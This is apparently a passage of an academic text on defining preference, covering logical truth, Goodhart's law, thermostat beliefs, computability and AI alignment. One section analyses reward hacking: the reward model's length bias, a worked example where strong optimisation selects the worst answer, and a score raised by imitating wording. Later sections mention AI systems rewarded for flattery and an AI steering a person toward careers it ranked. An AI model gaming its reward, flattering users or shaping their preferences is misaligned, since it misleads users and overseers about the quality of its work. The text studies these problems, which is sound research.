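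Imagine a philosopher who believes that only finitely many objects exist. She can consistently add that the sentence isn't a truth of logic, since logic shouldn't depend on how many things there are. But under Tarski's definition, the sentence would be a logical truth if she were right about the number of objects, because there would be no infinite models and the sentence is true in all the others. Etchemendy objects that the definition gives the right verdict only because of a fact about the number of objects, which is irrelevant to the concept of logical truth. He doesn't claim that the philosopher is right about the world, or even that she could be.

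Vann McGee showed that the same argument would also rule out good definitions. A philosopher who thinks there are no sets can still consistently say that some sentences aren't logically true. But models are sets, so if there were no sets, no sentence would be false in any model, and every sentence would count as logically true. By this standard, almost any mathematical definition of an informal concept would fail, including a definition of the natural numbers that Etchemendy himself considers good. MacFarlane therefore reads the complaint more charitably. He takes it to be about the possible interpretations of our words, which the sets only represent, the way a model aeroplane represents a real one.

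Stewart Shapiro and William Hanson propose that we also consider interpretations in other possible worlds. It is then enough that there *could* be infinitely many objects. But the philosopher might believe there couldn't be, and still deny that the sentence is a truth of logic. If we answer that an infinity of objects is at least logically possible, we are relying on the concept we wanted to define.

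MacFarlane himself answers by comparing a name's value to a ship's latitude. A ship's latitude depends only on where the ship is, but the coordinate system determines the range of possible latitudes, which includes 90 degrees south even though no ship can sail to the South Pole. Similarly, he argues, the range of possible values for a name depends on the kind of word a name is, not on which objects exist or could exist. This blocks the argument, but some people will find a possible value that no possible object could supply harder to understand than logical truth.

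Other replies deny that Tarski's definition had to capture an existing concept. Bianchetti (2011) argues that there is no single intuitive concept of consequence to capture. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, Tarski expects any precise definition of consequence to have some arbitrary features. Bates (1999) argues that if Tarski meant to analyse the concept, he failed, and gives reasons to think that he did mean to.

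If we treat the definition as an explication, getting the right results for the wrong reason is harmless as long as the results stay right wherever people use the definition. Mathematicians can rely on the results staying right, because they already assume there are infinitely many sets, and no future event will change how many there are.

Someone who defines preference has no such guarantee. The interview definition is right about the visitor because she is honest and nobody is pressing her. If her host had just opened a coffee shop, she might politely say that she preferred coffee, and the definition would imply that she did. The definition is right about the thermostat only because thermostats don't talk. If the manufacturer added a loudspeaker that played the words "I'd rather it were warmer", the definition would imply that the thermostat had a preference. The reason for a verdict matters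 because it determines which changes to the case would reverse the verdict.

### When people aim at the definition

Some of those changes happen because people use the definition. The best-known statement of this problem is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a hotel chain asks its guests whether they prefer its rooms to those of its rivals. The answers are reasonable evidence of what guests prefer until the chain pays its managers a bonus for every "yes". Then some managers will offer chocolates with the questionnaire, and others will avoid giving it to guests who have complained.

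The same thing happens with the reward models used to train chatbots. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) notes that these models give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers. This bias may hardly matter while a chatbot writes ordinary answers, but training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly only because of the bias.

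*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with an invented example. A chatbot can give three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their scores on an irrelevant feature, such as length, are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The reward is 60% quality and 40% irrelevant feature, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst answer gets the highest reward, 0.02 more than the best answer.

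Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. If the chatbot originally gives the three answers 60%, 39% and 1% of the time, the averages change as follows.

| Strength of optimisation | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Weak (λ = 0.1) | 0.60 | 0.85 |
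| Strong (λ = 0.005) | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Very strong (λ = 0.002) | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, the chatbot gives the best answer more often, and quality improves. Then it switches to the worst answer, which was so rare at the start that someone checking the reward model on a hundred ordinary answers would have seen it about once.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2023. Asking people to judge huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised a chatbot's answers against the smaller models. The score from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell. When they picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the large model's score closely followed this formula:

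d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and according to the formula, the whole improvement disappears at twice that distance. The experiment shows how one model drifts from another, so it is only indirect evidence about people's preferences.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports a result by Wahi from the same year, in which changing a program's instructions raised its "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The program achieved this by imitating wording, and it became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its actual task. This happened while someone was improving instructions, not training a chatbot on a learned reward, so the problem isn't limited to reward models.

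An inaccurate measure can be harmless. If a reward model adds 10 points to every answer, all its scores are wrong, but the best answer still has the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explains that errors do harm when they favour the answers that optimisation selects.

Researchers can retrain a reward model on new human judgements as the chatbot changes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the divergence, but each round helps less than the last. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the finished chatbot against human judgements not used in its training.

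Carlsmith reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that we couldn't even build a machine that maximised the number of paperclips, because it would make borderline objects that fitted its concept of a paperclip but not ours. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the optimisation actually applied to it. A program that avoids lying while it books a flight tests the concept of honesty much less than one that tries to be as honest as possible. But he concedes that a program can also look for actions that its rules narrowly fail to forbid.

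His reply seems right, and it applies to preference too. A hospital can use a rough definition to check a treatment plan against the patient's preferences. The same definition could be dangerous in a program that searches through millions of plans for the one with the highest score.

### Whether thermostats have beliefs

A definition that people can exploit usually omits something that normally accompanies what it measures. An old dispute about thermostats shows how much a short definition can omit. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He ascribed only three to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no beliefs about other subjects, such as the weather or history.

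McCarthy had criteria for saying that a machine has beliefs. Its supposed beliefs should be reasonably consistent and change sensibly when it gets new information. Together with its goals, they should explain what it does, and we shouldn't ascribe more of them than we need. The thermostat meets these criteria. He admitted that describing a thermostat this way achieves little, since we understand thermostats well without mentioning beliefs, but the description fits every thermostat, however it measures temperature. Ascribing beliefs is more useful for complicated machines. If a shared computer won't run someone's program, an engineer may find the fault sooner by asking whether the computer believes that this user has used up his quota.

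Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought it was absurd to say that a thermostat has beliefs. He held that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and he saw nothing like these differences in "the hunk of metal on the wall". He argued that if the thermostat has beliefs, minds are everywhere, and the theory can't explain how a mind differs from a liver.

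McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he ascribed beliefs only to machines that we can best describe in this way. If we tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, she will understand at once what is going to happen. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to count no sheep or one sheep, but it would be odd for a number system to leave out 0 and 1.

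Searle was too quick to treat one conflict with a clear case as a refutation, because an explication may depart from our judgment about such a case if the benefits are large enough. But he was right that McCarthy's theory doesn't explain what is special about minds. McCarthy wanted to describe and repair machines, and he didn't need to know what is special about minds to do that.

Armstrong sides with Searle for a different reason. He thinks a rich concept comes with a *web of connotations*, many properties that usually occur together and that nobody has fully listed. A good person, for example, is normally also kind, loyal, truthful and considerate. We could reduce this to a single principle, such as doing whatever most increases everyone's welfare. People who live by that principle are often kind and loyal too. But a machine that followed only the principle would look after an elderly relative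 only as long as doing so was the best use of its time.

Beliefs about temperature have a web too. A thermostat in direct sunlight will switch off the heating in a cold room. A person who got the same reading could notice the sunlight, distrust the reading and move the thermometer into the shade. McCarthy can say that the thermostat has a false belief, as it does when the child holds up the candle, but the thermostat has no way of discovering its mistake. Armstrong concludes that its internal state is better described as tracking the current in a wire, which happens to correlate with the temperature in a normal hallway.

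Preference also has many related connotations. Someone who prefers the sea to the mountains will usually book a holiday by the sea and look forward to it. She will probably be disappointed if the hotel cancels, and she can give some reason for her choice. If we define preference by choice, we capture the booking but leave out the anticipation, the disappointment and the reasons.

### When it is right to drop the rest

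Carnap would say that explication is meant to leave out parts of the ordinary concept, and that temperature is useful because it leaves out how warm a room feels. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) uses the example of Tarski, who stated which features of logical consequence his definition had to preserve. True premises must guarantee a true conclusion, and must still do so if we systematically replace the non-logical words with others. He was then free to ignore every other association of the word "follows".

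A definition that tries to keep the whole web will be long and probably vague, and its parts can conflict. For example, the smoker's choices and his regrets both belong to the web, but they support different answers about what he prefers.

We can reasonably drop a property if nothing we want to do depends on it, or if it will keep accompanying the properties we retain. A travel agent who forecasts bookings can ignore how much people look forward to their holidays. Armstrong's warning applies when people use the definition in conditions where the properties no longer occur together and nobody is there to notice. Suppose a care robot learns that patients prefer whatever they accept. This is roughly true of alert patients, who refuse food they dislike. But a heavily sedated patient may swallow anything, and the robot will infer that he prefers it. His relatives would notice that he showed no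 pleasure and gave no reasons, but the designers left pleasure and reasons out of the definition.

### Tests for a definition

A judge can look for these failures before anyone relies on a definition by constructing a case that meets only one of two rival definitions. For example, a shopper says she prefers free-range eggs but always buys the cheapest. The interview definition implies that she prefers the free-range eggs, and the choice definition implies that she doesn't. If speakers are confident about whether she does, the judge should add her case to the list of clear cases. If they hesitate, either definition may be acceptable, but its author should state what it implies about her.

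The judge should also check how the defined concept relates to other concepts. The interview definition gets all eight verdicts right, but it violates the condition that a person can be wrong about her own preferences. Under this definition, the employee who said she wanted to be promoted, then felt relieved when she wasn't, was right when she said it. Saying that the visitor gave her answer because she prefers tea would also explain nothing, since preferring tea would just mean being disposed to give that answer.

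Another test is to keep the person's preference fixed and change something else. We can let a different person ask the question, offer the options in a different order, or give the thermostat a loudspeaker. If the definition's verdict changes, it depended on something irrelevant. Etchemendy's argument works the same way, by changing the number of objects in the world.

Finally, the judge can ask what someone would do to get the highest possible score by any means. Under the interview definition, she could intimidate people into saying they were satisfied. If preference is defined as whatever people choose, she could hide the drawbacks of the option she wanted them to take. If it is defined as expected enjoyment, she could lie about what was coming. A definition with such a weakness may still be a good measure as long as nobody has both a reason and an opportunity to exploit it.

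A definition can pass all these tests and still fail on the next case somebody thinks of. Definitions in logic and mathematics can have two stronger kinds of support.

### Squeezing arguments

In 1967, the logician Georg Kreisel showed how to prove something about an informal concept. He addressed a gap in Tarski's definition that resembles McGee's point. Informally, a sentence is valid if it is true under every interpretation, including interpretations about all sets. But there are too many sets to form a set, so none of Tarski's models contains them all. It therefore seems that a sentence could be true in every model but false about all sets taken together.

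Kreisel ruled this out for *first-order logic*, the part of logic that deals with words such as "and", "not", "all" and "some" when "all" and "some" range over individual objects. His argument has three steps:

1. If we can prove a sentence from the standard rules of logic, it is informally valid, because each rule is plainly correct under any interpretation.
2. If a sentence is informally valid, it is true in every model, because every model is one of the interpretations.
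3. If a sentence is true in every model, we can prove it from the standard rules. Kurt Gödel proved this in 1929.

The steps form a circle, so provability, informal validity and truth in every model all apply to exactly the same sentences. Philosophers call this a *squeezing argument* because it traps the informal concept between two exact ones. The informal concept appears only in the first two steps, which hardly anyone disputes, and a theorem proves the remaining step. The argument shows that the definition picks out the right sentences, but it doesn't fully answer Etchemendy, who objected that a good analysis should guarantee this without the help of a theorem.

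To squeeze preference, we would need one exact condition that is clearly sufficient for preferring A to B and another that is clearly necessary. A plausible sufficient condition is that someone who is calm and well informed says A is better, picks it every time and never regrets it. A plausible necessary condition is that she would favour A in at least some circumstances. But we would also need a theorem that everyone who meets the necessary condition meets the sufficient one, and this is false. A smoker who wants to quit on Monday but smokes on Tuesday meets only the necessary condition. The most disputed cases are of this kind, and a stricter proof wouldn't remove them, because such people exist.

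### Definitions that turned out to be equivalent

The other kind of support comes from computability. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted an exact definition of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church used a notation for functions called the λ-calculus, Gödel used systems of equations, and Alan Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. These definitions look very different, but mathematicians proved that they cover exactly the same functions. The claim that they also match the informal concept is called the *Church–Turing thesis*.

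Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, consider this agreement good evidence but think there are better arguments. One is Turing's, which starts with a person calculating with pen and paper. She can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number at once, and be in only finitely many states of mind. A Turing machine can therefore do any calculation she can, by reading one symbol at a time and following a finite table of rules. Another is Saul Kripke's argument that calculation is a kind of deduction. If we can express every deduction in first-order logic, a Turing machine can carry out every calculation, because it can search through all the proofs.

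These arguments matter because definitions can agree by sharing a mistake, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are right. Turing's argument starts from the informal concept, so it gives us a reason to think the definitions agree because they are right.

Economists have also proved that some of their definitions are equivalent. If we know what a person would choose from every pair and every trio of a finite set of options, then her choices satisfy the weak axiom exactly when a complete and transitive ranking accounts for them, and any such ranking can be represented by a utility function. But the axiom, the ranking and the utility function all express the same information about her choices, and they are equivalent only for people who meet the conditions. Definitions that start from different ideas about preference don't agree in this way. The paralysed patient has a preference under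 a definition based on mental states but not under the choice definition, and an idealised definition may reverse that preference.

### A closer comparison

Preference has more in common with another concept from computer science, *feasible* computation. Many calculations are possible in principle but would take longer than the age of the universe, so computer scientists also want to define which ones are feasible. The usual definition, which goes back to 1965 papers by Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, counts a problem as feasible if some program solves it in at most a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the input. The class of these problems is called P.

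The definition has a lot in its favour. It gives the same result for most kinds of computer, and if we combine two feasible programs in the usual ways, the result is feasible too. It counts a program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of size n as feasible, although nobody could run it, but problems people care about rarely need such programs. For linear programming, a common kind of planning problem, researchers have reduced the exponent from 4 to about 2.4.

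Even so, Ladha and colleagues conclude that nobody can show that feasible computation *has to* mean P. Specialists in one field regard even reading the whole input as infeasible. On the other hand, most people would say that calculating Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) is feasible, because each step is a simple addition. Yet the number of steps needed just to write down the answer grows exponentially with the length of the input. The input for the millionth Fibonacci number is only seven digits long, but the answer has more than 200,000 digits.

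They also try to repeat Turing's argument for a person with limited time and paper. The result is a Turing machine with a limited number of steps, but the argument doesn't show that the limit must be a polynomial. Turing avoided this difficulty because he was defining what a person could calculate with unlimited time and paper.

Ladha and colleagues think no routine argument could show that feasible computation must be exactly P. If we also let the person toss coins, the same reasoning leads to BPP, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it may use random choices and occasionally make mistakes. The argument would therefore have to settle whether BPP is larger than P, which mathematicians have failed to do for decades.

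This goes a little too far, because we could specify at the start that we mean computation without coin flips. But then we would have chosen P partly by stipulation, which supports their conclusion that the informal concept doesn't require P.

With preference, too, we have to decide how much a person may know, how long they may think and which of their impulses count. If we specify that we mean what a smoker prefers when he is calm, the definition gives a clear answer, but the ordinary concept of preference gives us no reason to choose that moment over another.

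## Choosing between rival definitions, or using more than one

Where ordinary usage leaves a question about preference open, we have to choose a definition based on what we want to use it for. The table below lists the verdicts of the five kinds of definition on the test cases. "Yes" means the definition gives the ordinary verdict, or one that speakers accept. "Added" means it does so only with information or an assumption from outside the definition. "Varies" means the verdict depends on the version of the definition or on details of the case.

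| Definition | Tea | Petrol | Apple | Smoker | Patient | Friend | Blink | Thermostat | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Yes | Added | Added | Yes | Added | Added | Added | No | High | Good for forecasts | High |
| Inferred reward | Added | Added | Added | Yes | Added | Added | Added | Added | High once the planner is fixed | Good for forecasts, fair for welfare | Medium |
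| Mental models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Added | Yes | Yes | Low to medium | Little tested | Low |
| Reflection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Varies | Yes | Yes | Low, or medium for a named correction | Good for welfare | Medium |
| Physical description | Yes | Varies | Yes | Yes | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Nothing usable yet | Low |

The inferred reward row is mostly "added" because nearly every verdict depends on which planner we assume. In the reflection row, we assume that a mental-state account supplies the preferences a person starts with, since otherwise the definition wouldn't cover blinks and thermostats at all. The versions in the last row give different verdicts. Under Kosoy's formula, for example, people have only the goals they are unusually good at achieving, so it would probably miss the woman's wish for her distant friend.

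The definition based on mental models does best on the test cases, but it isn't useful to a supermarket manager because it requires her to examine her customers' brains.

### Three purposes, three sets of weights

We can grade each definition from 0 to 5 on each criterion to see how the purpose affects the choice. Fruitfulness needs two columns, because a definition can be good for predictions but bad for judging welfare. For reflection, we grade the version limited to named corrections, such as "what he would choose if he knew the treatment was painless".

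| Definition | Similarity | Exactness | Predictions | Welfare | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Inferred reward | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mental models | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reflection | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Physical description | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For each purpose, we then divide ten points of weight among the criteria, multiply each grade by its weight and add the results. The manager wants good forecasts from a method simple enough to run on thousands of products. With her weights, choice scores 1 × 2 + 2 × 5 + 4 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 43.

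| Purpose | Similarity | Exactness | Predictions | Welfare | Simplicity | Highest totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting purchases | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | Choice 43, inferred reward 40, reflection 23 |
| Judging welfare | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Reflection 41, inferred reward 32, mental models 32 |
| Instructing an artificial agent | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Reflection 36, inferred reward 35, mental models 34 |

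The manager's result is fairly fragile. If she moves one point from simplicity to predictions, choice and inferred reward tie at 42. If she moves two, inferred reward wins by 44 to 41. She might have good reason to move points this way if the government were about to tax sugar, because past sales are a poor guide to what people will buy at prices they have never faced.

The welfare result is much more robust. Reflection still comes first if the economist moves any two points among her four criteria.

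The result for the artificial agent is weak because small changes in the weights change which definition comes first. Moving one point of weight from similarity to exactness puts inferred reward first, by 36 to 35. Moving two points from exactness to similarity puts mental models first, by 40 to 38. Two engineers who agreed on every grade but differed slightly about how much exactness matters could therefore build robots that act on different concepts of preference.

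### Why the totals can't decide

The grades are judgements. If we lowered reflection's grade for exactness from 3 to 2, reflection would drop from first place to third for the artificial agent. The grades are also only rankings, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Adding them up is the same mistake as adding the commuter's ordinal utilities to her neighbour's.

Adding scores also lets a strength make up for any weakness. But a definition on which paralysed patients have no preferences is unacceptable in a hospital, however simple it is. It is better to exclude such definitions first and then grade the rest. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, recommend this structure for the aims of AI systems. They want a system to be as competent as possible within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. For example, it may write a persuasive sales pitch, but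 it may not invent a customer's testimonial, even if that would make the pitch sell better.

There is also no general set of weights. Brun (2017), in *Conceptual re-engineering*, argues that only for a specific project can we decide how much each criterion counts and how much similarity we would give up for it. The arithmetic still helps locate a disagreement. Instead of arguing about what preference really is, the two engineers can discuss whether it matters more that everyone applies their robot's rules in the same way or that the robot is right about unusual patients.

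### Keeping several definitions

If different purposes favour different definitions, perhaps we should keep more than one. Carnap did this in a 1945 article, where he distinguished two concepts that shared the name "probability". One is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, as when a detective says that the butler is probably guilty. The other is how often something happens in the long run, such as how often a loaded die lands on six. Carnap thought that each concept deserved its own explicatum, so people studying evidence and people studying frequencies didn't have to be rivals.

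We could likewise speak of a person's *choice preferences* and her *informed preferences*. An economist writing about a pension scheme could use the first to forecast how many employees will join, and the second to judge whether joining is good for them. She would only have to say which one she meant each time.

Having more than one definition is sometimes harmless, as with Zermelo's and von Neumann's definitions of the number two. Brun splits explication into two tasks. We first decide which cases the old concept should cover, for example by no longer counting whales as fish. We then replace the adjusted concept with something in the new theory. Definitions that differ only in the second task, as Zermelo's and von Neumann's do, always cover the same cases.

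The rival definitions of preference also differ in the first task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of asking people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, and having it might even be good for them, but many might still think it wrong, all things considered, to let it copy other people's work. These three kinds of preference then conflict, but the company still has to decide whether to release the chatbot.

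A household robot would face the same problem with the smoker. On Monday he tells it never to buy him cigarettes, and on Tuesday he orders it to buy some. His choice preference on Tuesday is for cigarettes, but his informed preference may be against them. Naming the two concepts makes the conflict clear but doesn't settle whether the robot should buy them.

The two concepts of probability can usually be connected. If all we know about a die is that it lands on six 30% of the time, our evidence supports a six on the next throw to degree 0.3. No such rule connects a person's choices with what she would choose if she were better informed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and points out that it is unclear which layer should have authority. Someone who keeps several definitions therefore needs a rule for which one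 prevails, and has to defend that rule on moral or practical grounds. The robot's rule might be to follow the smoker's present orders unless he asked it in advance not to.

### Revising a system of concepts together

So far, we have changed the definition of preference while leaving related concepts alone. Brun thinks this is a limitation of Carnap's method, which proceeds one concept at a time in a fixed order. He proposes combining it with *reflective equilibrium*, which Goodman described for logic. We start with general rules and judgements we already accept about particular inferences. When a rule conflicts with a judgement, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep, and continue until the rules and judgements agree.

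Brun gives an example of a rule of classical logic that seems to fail. From "If I put sugar in the tea, it will taste fine", the rule lets us infer "If I put sugar and diesel oil in the tea, it will taste fine". Most people would reject this inference, which gives them a reason to reject the rule. But a defender of classical logic may still accept the inference, because the theory behind the rule is simple and covers a great deal.

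Brun adds two requirements to Goodman's. The result must respect our initial judgements well enough that we haven't changed the subject, and it must have the virtues we want from a theory, such as simplicity and wide scope. These are Carnap's criteria, but now we apply them to the whole system.

We can try this with preference, belief, choice and welfare, starting with two simple principles:

1. People choose what they prefer.
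2. People are better off when they get what they prefer.

The man with the petrol is a counterexample to the first principle. We don't want to say that he preferred petrol, so we change the principle to say that people choose what they *believe* will get them what they prefer. We also need to narrow what counts as a choice. If every useful movement counted, we would have to say that the man chose to blink, but we can avoid this by counting a movement as a choice only if the person's beliefs and preferences caused it.

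The second principle implies that the flourishing of the woman's distant friend makes her better off even though she never learns of it, which many people doubt. We could keep the principle by counting only wishes about her own life as preferences. But suppose she once sent him money anonymously. The first principle explains her choice by her preference that he do well, and we would lose that explanation. We lose less if we change the second principle instead, so that only the satisfaction of preferences about her own life makes her better off. A welfare economist who revised the concept of preference in isolation might have chosen the first change without noticing that it leaves her choice unexplained.

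Sometimes a person has to give up a judgement that conflicts with a principle. Someone might begin by insisting that the smoker never prefers to smoke, even as he lights the cigarette. The revised first principle implies that he does prefer to smoke at that moment. She may decide to give up her judgement because it was weak from the start and the principle explains so many other choices.

The method doesn't guarantee a single result. Goodman accepted that people could reach different systems, each in equilibrium, and Brun agrees. For example, someone who is certain that the friend's success makes the woman's life better could keep the second principle as it was. Brun also admits that we still lack a detailed account of what it means for judgements and principles to agree, or of how to weigh one against the other. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is There a Defensible Conception of Reflective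 Equilibrium?*, review the main objections to the method and ask what features it would need to answer each one.

### The case against starting with preference

Some critics think preference is the wrong concept to revise. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons. They call preference a *thin* concept because it conveys only that one thing ranks above another, whereas *thick* concepts such as beauty, humour and health also describe the thing they evaluate.

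Suppose two friends both prefer one film to another, one friend because it is funnier and the other because it is shorter. Their rankings are the same, but they will disagree about a third film that is very funny and very long. We can't predict this disagreement from their rankings alone, and neither could a program that chose films for them.

We could try to fix this by recording how funny and how long each film is, and estimating how much each friend cares about each feature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is an improvement but not enough. Some values aren't features that a program can measure directly. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. The method also assumes that people can always trade one value off against another. In their example, someone has to choose between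 staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. They cite experiments in which people had such gaps in their preferences.

They accept rankings for some choices. When people buy groceries or plan a journey, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort, so a single ranking represents their preferences well enough. But it is a mistake to extend such a ranking to the rest of a person's life.

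As an alternative, they model decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates her options by each of her values separately, then combines these evaluations as far as she can, and finally acts on the result. They propose that AI systems be aligned with standards suited to their role instead of with preferences, and that everyone affected negotiate those standards. A good assistant would help the would-be migrant understand both options without pretending to know which is better.

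The criticism applies to much current work. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute.

But some of the criticism applies more to particular definitions than to preference itself. If we define preference as a comparison and allow a person to have no view about some pairs, as our similarity conditions do, the migrant is a problem only for people who insist on a utility function. A ranking also doesn't have to include the reasons behind it, just as a bank balance helps us work out what someone can afford without showing how she earned the money. IEAI (2026), a brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, says that methods based on preferences have a practical advantage because they let developers assign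 values to options and connect those options with abstract moral concepts.

The alternative also relies on preferences. The second stage of the three-stage model produces a ranking, possibly with gaps, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers. If a user asks for a quiet hotel, the assistant can't work out from any standard for good assistants whether he would accept a longer walk to get one. So we still need a definition of preference, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem right that we also need to know a person's reasons to predict what she will prefer in new situations.

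Kazeev and Phan also reject preferences as the target for AI, but for a different reason. They think that even a consistent and complete description of people's values could lead an AI system to do harm, because many societies have done badly by acting on values their members really held. They add that negotiated standards may simply reflect the negotiators' bad values. People often reward an AI system for agreeing with them, for example, even though they say they want accurate answers, and Kazeev and Phan would hold the system to accuracy anyway. This is an argument about which preferences an AI system should satisfy. If a user prefers flattery, a definition that counts this as a preference is correct, whether or not the system should satisfy it.

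### Is there a fact for a definition to capture?

Both sides of that dispute can agree that people often construct their preferences when they need them. According to *Constructive Alignment*, people's interactions with AI systems help to construct their preferences as well as reveal them. The way we ask can also affect the answer, as it did for Lichtenstein and Slovic's students. If people have no settled preference until we ask, it isn't obvious what a definition could be right or wrong about.

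Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether there is anything for a definition of human preferences to capture. Dietrich and List think there is, and Lewis mostly does too, but one of Armstrong's readers denied it.

Preferences can be real even though people construct them. A woman who decides in a restaurant that she would rather have fish has a preference from then on, and a waiter who brings her beef has made a mistake. But that morning, there may have been no fact about whether she preferred fish.

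We can find out how settled a preference is by asking about it in different ways. The man with the petrol would refuse to drink it however we described the choice, provided he knew what it was. A parent asked whether she would rather her child recovered or died will give the same answer on any day and in any wording. In such cases a definition can be wrong about what the person prefers. The students' preferences between gambles were much less stable, and someone who hears about liposuction for the first time may adopt whichever view the first description suggests. A definition that gives a single answer in these cases attributes a settled preference to people who don't have one.

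Most people probably have both settled and unsettled preferences, so neither general view seems right. It would be a mistake to reject every definition because some preferences are unsettled, or to require a definition to rank every pair of options. The second mistake is more dangerous in a system that can influence people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an AI system that treats certain careers as best for someone who hasn't yet formed a preference between them, and steers her towards those careers. If she comes to want the career it picked, her answers will match its ranking, and nobody looking only at her answers could tell that the ranking came first.
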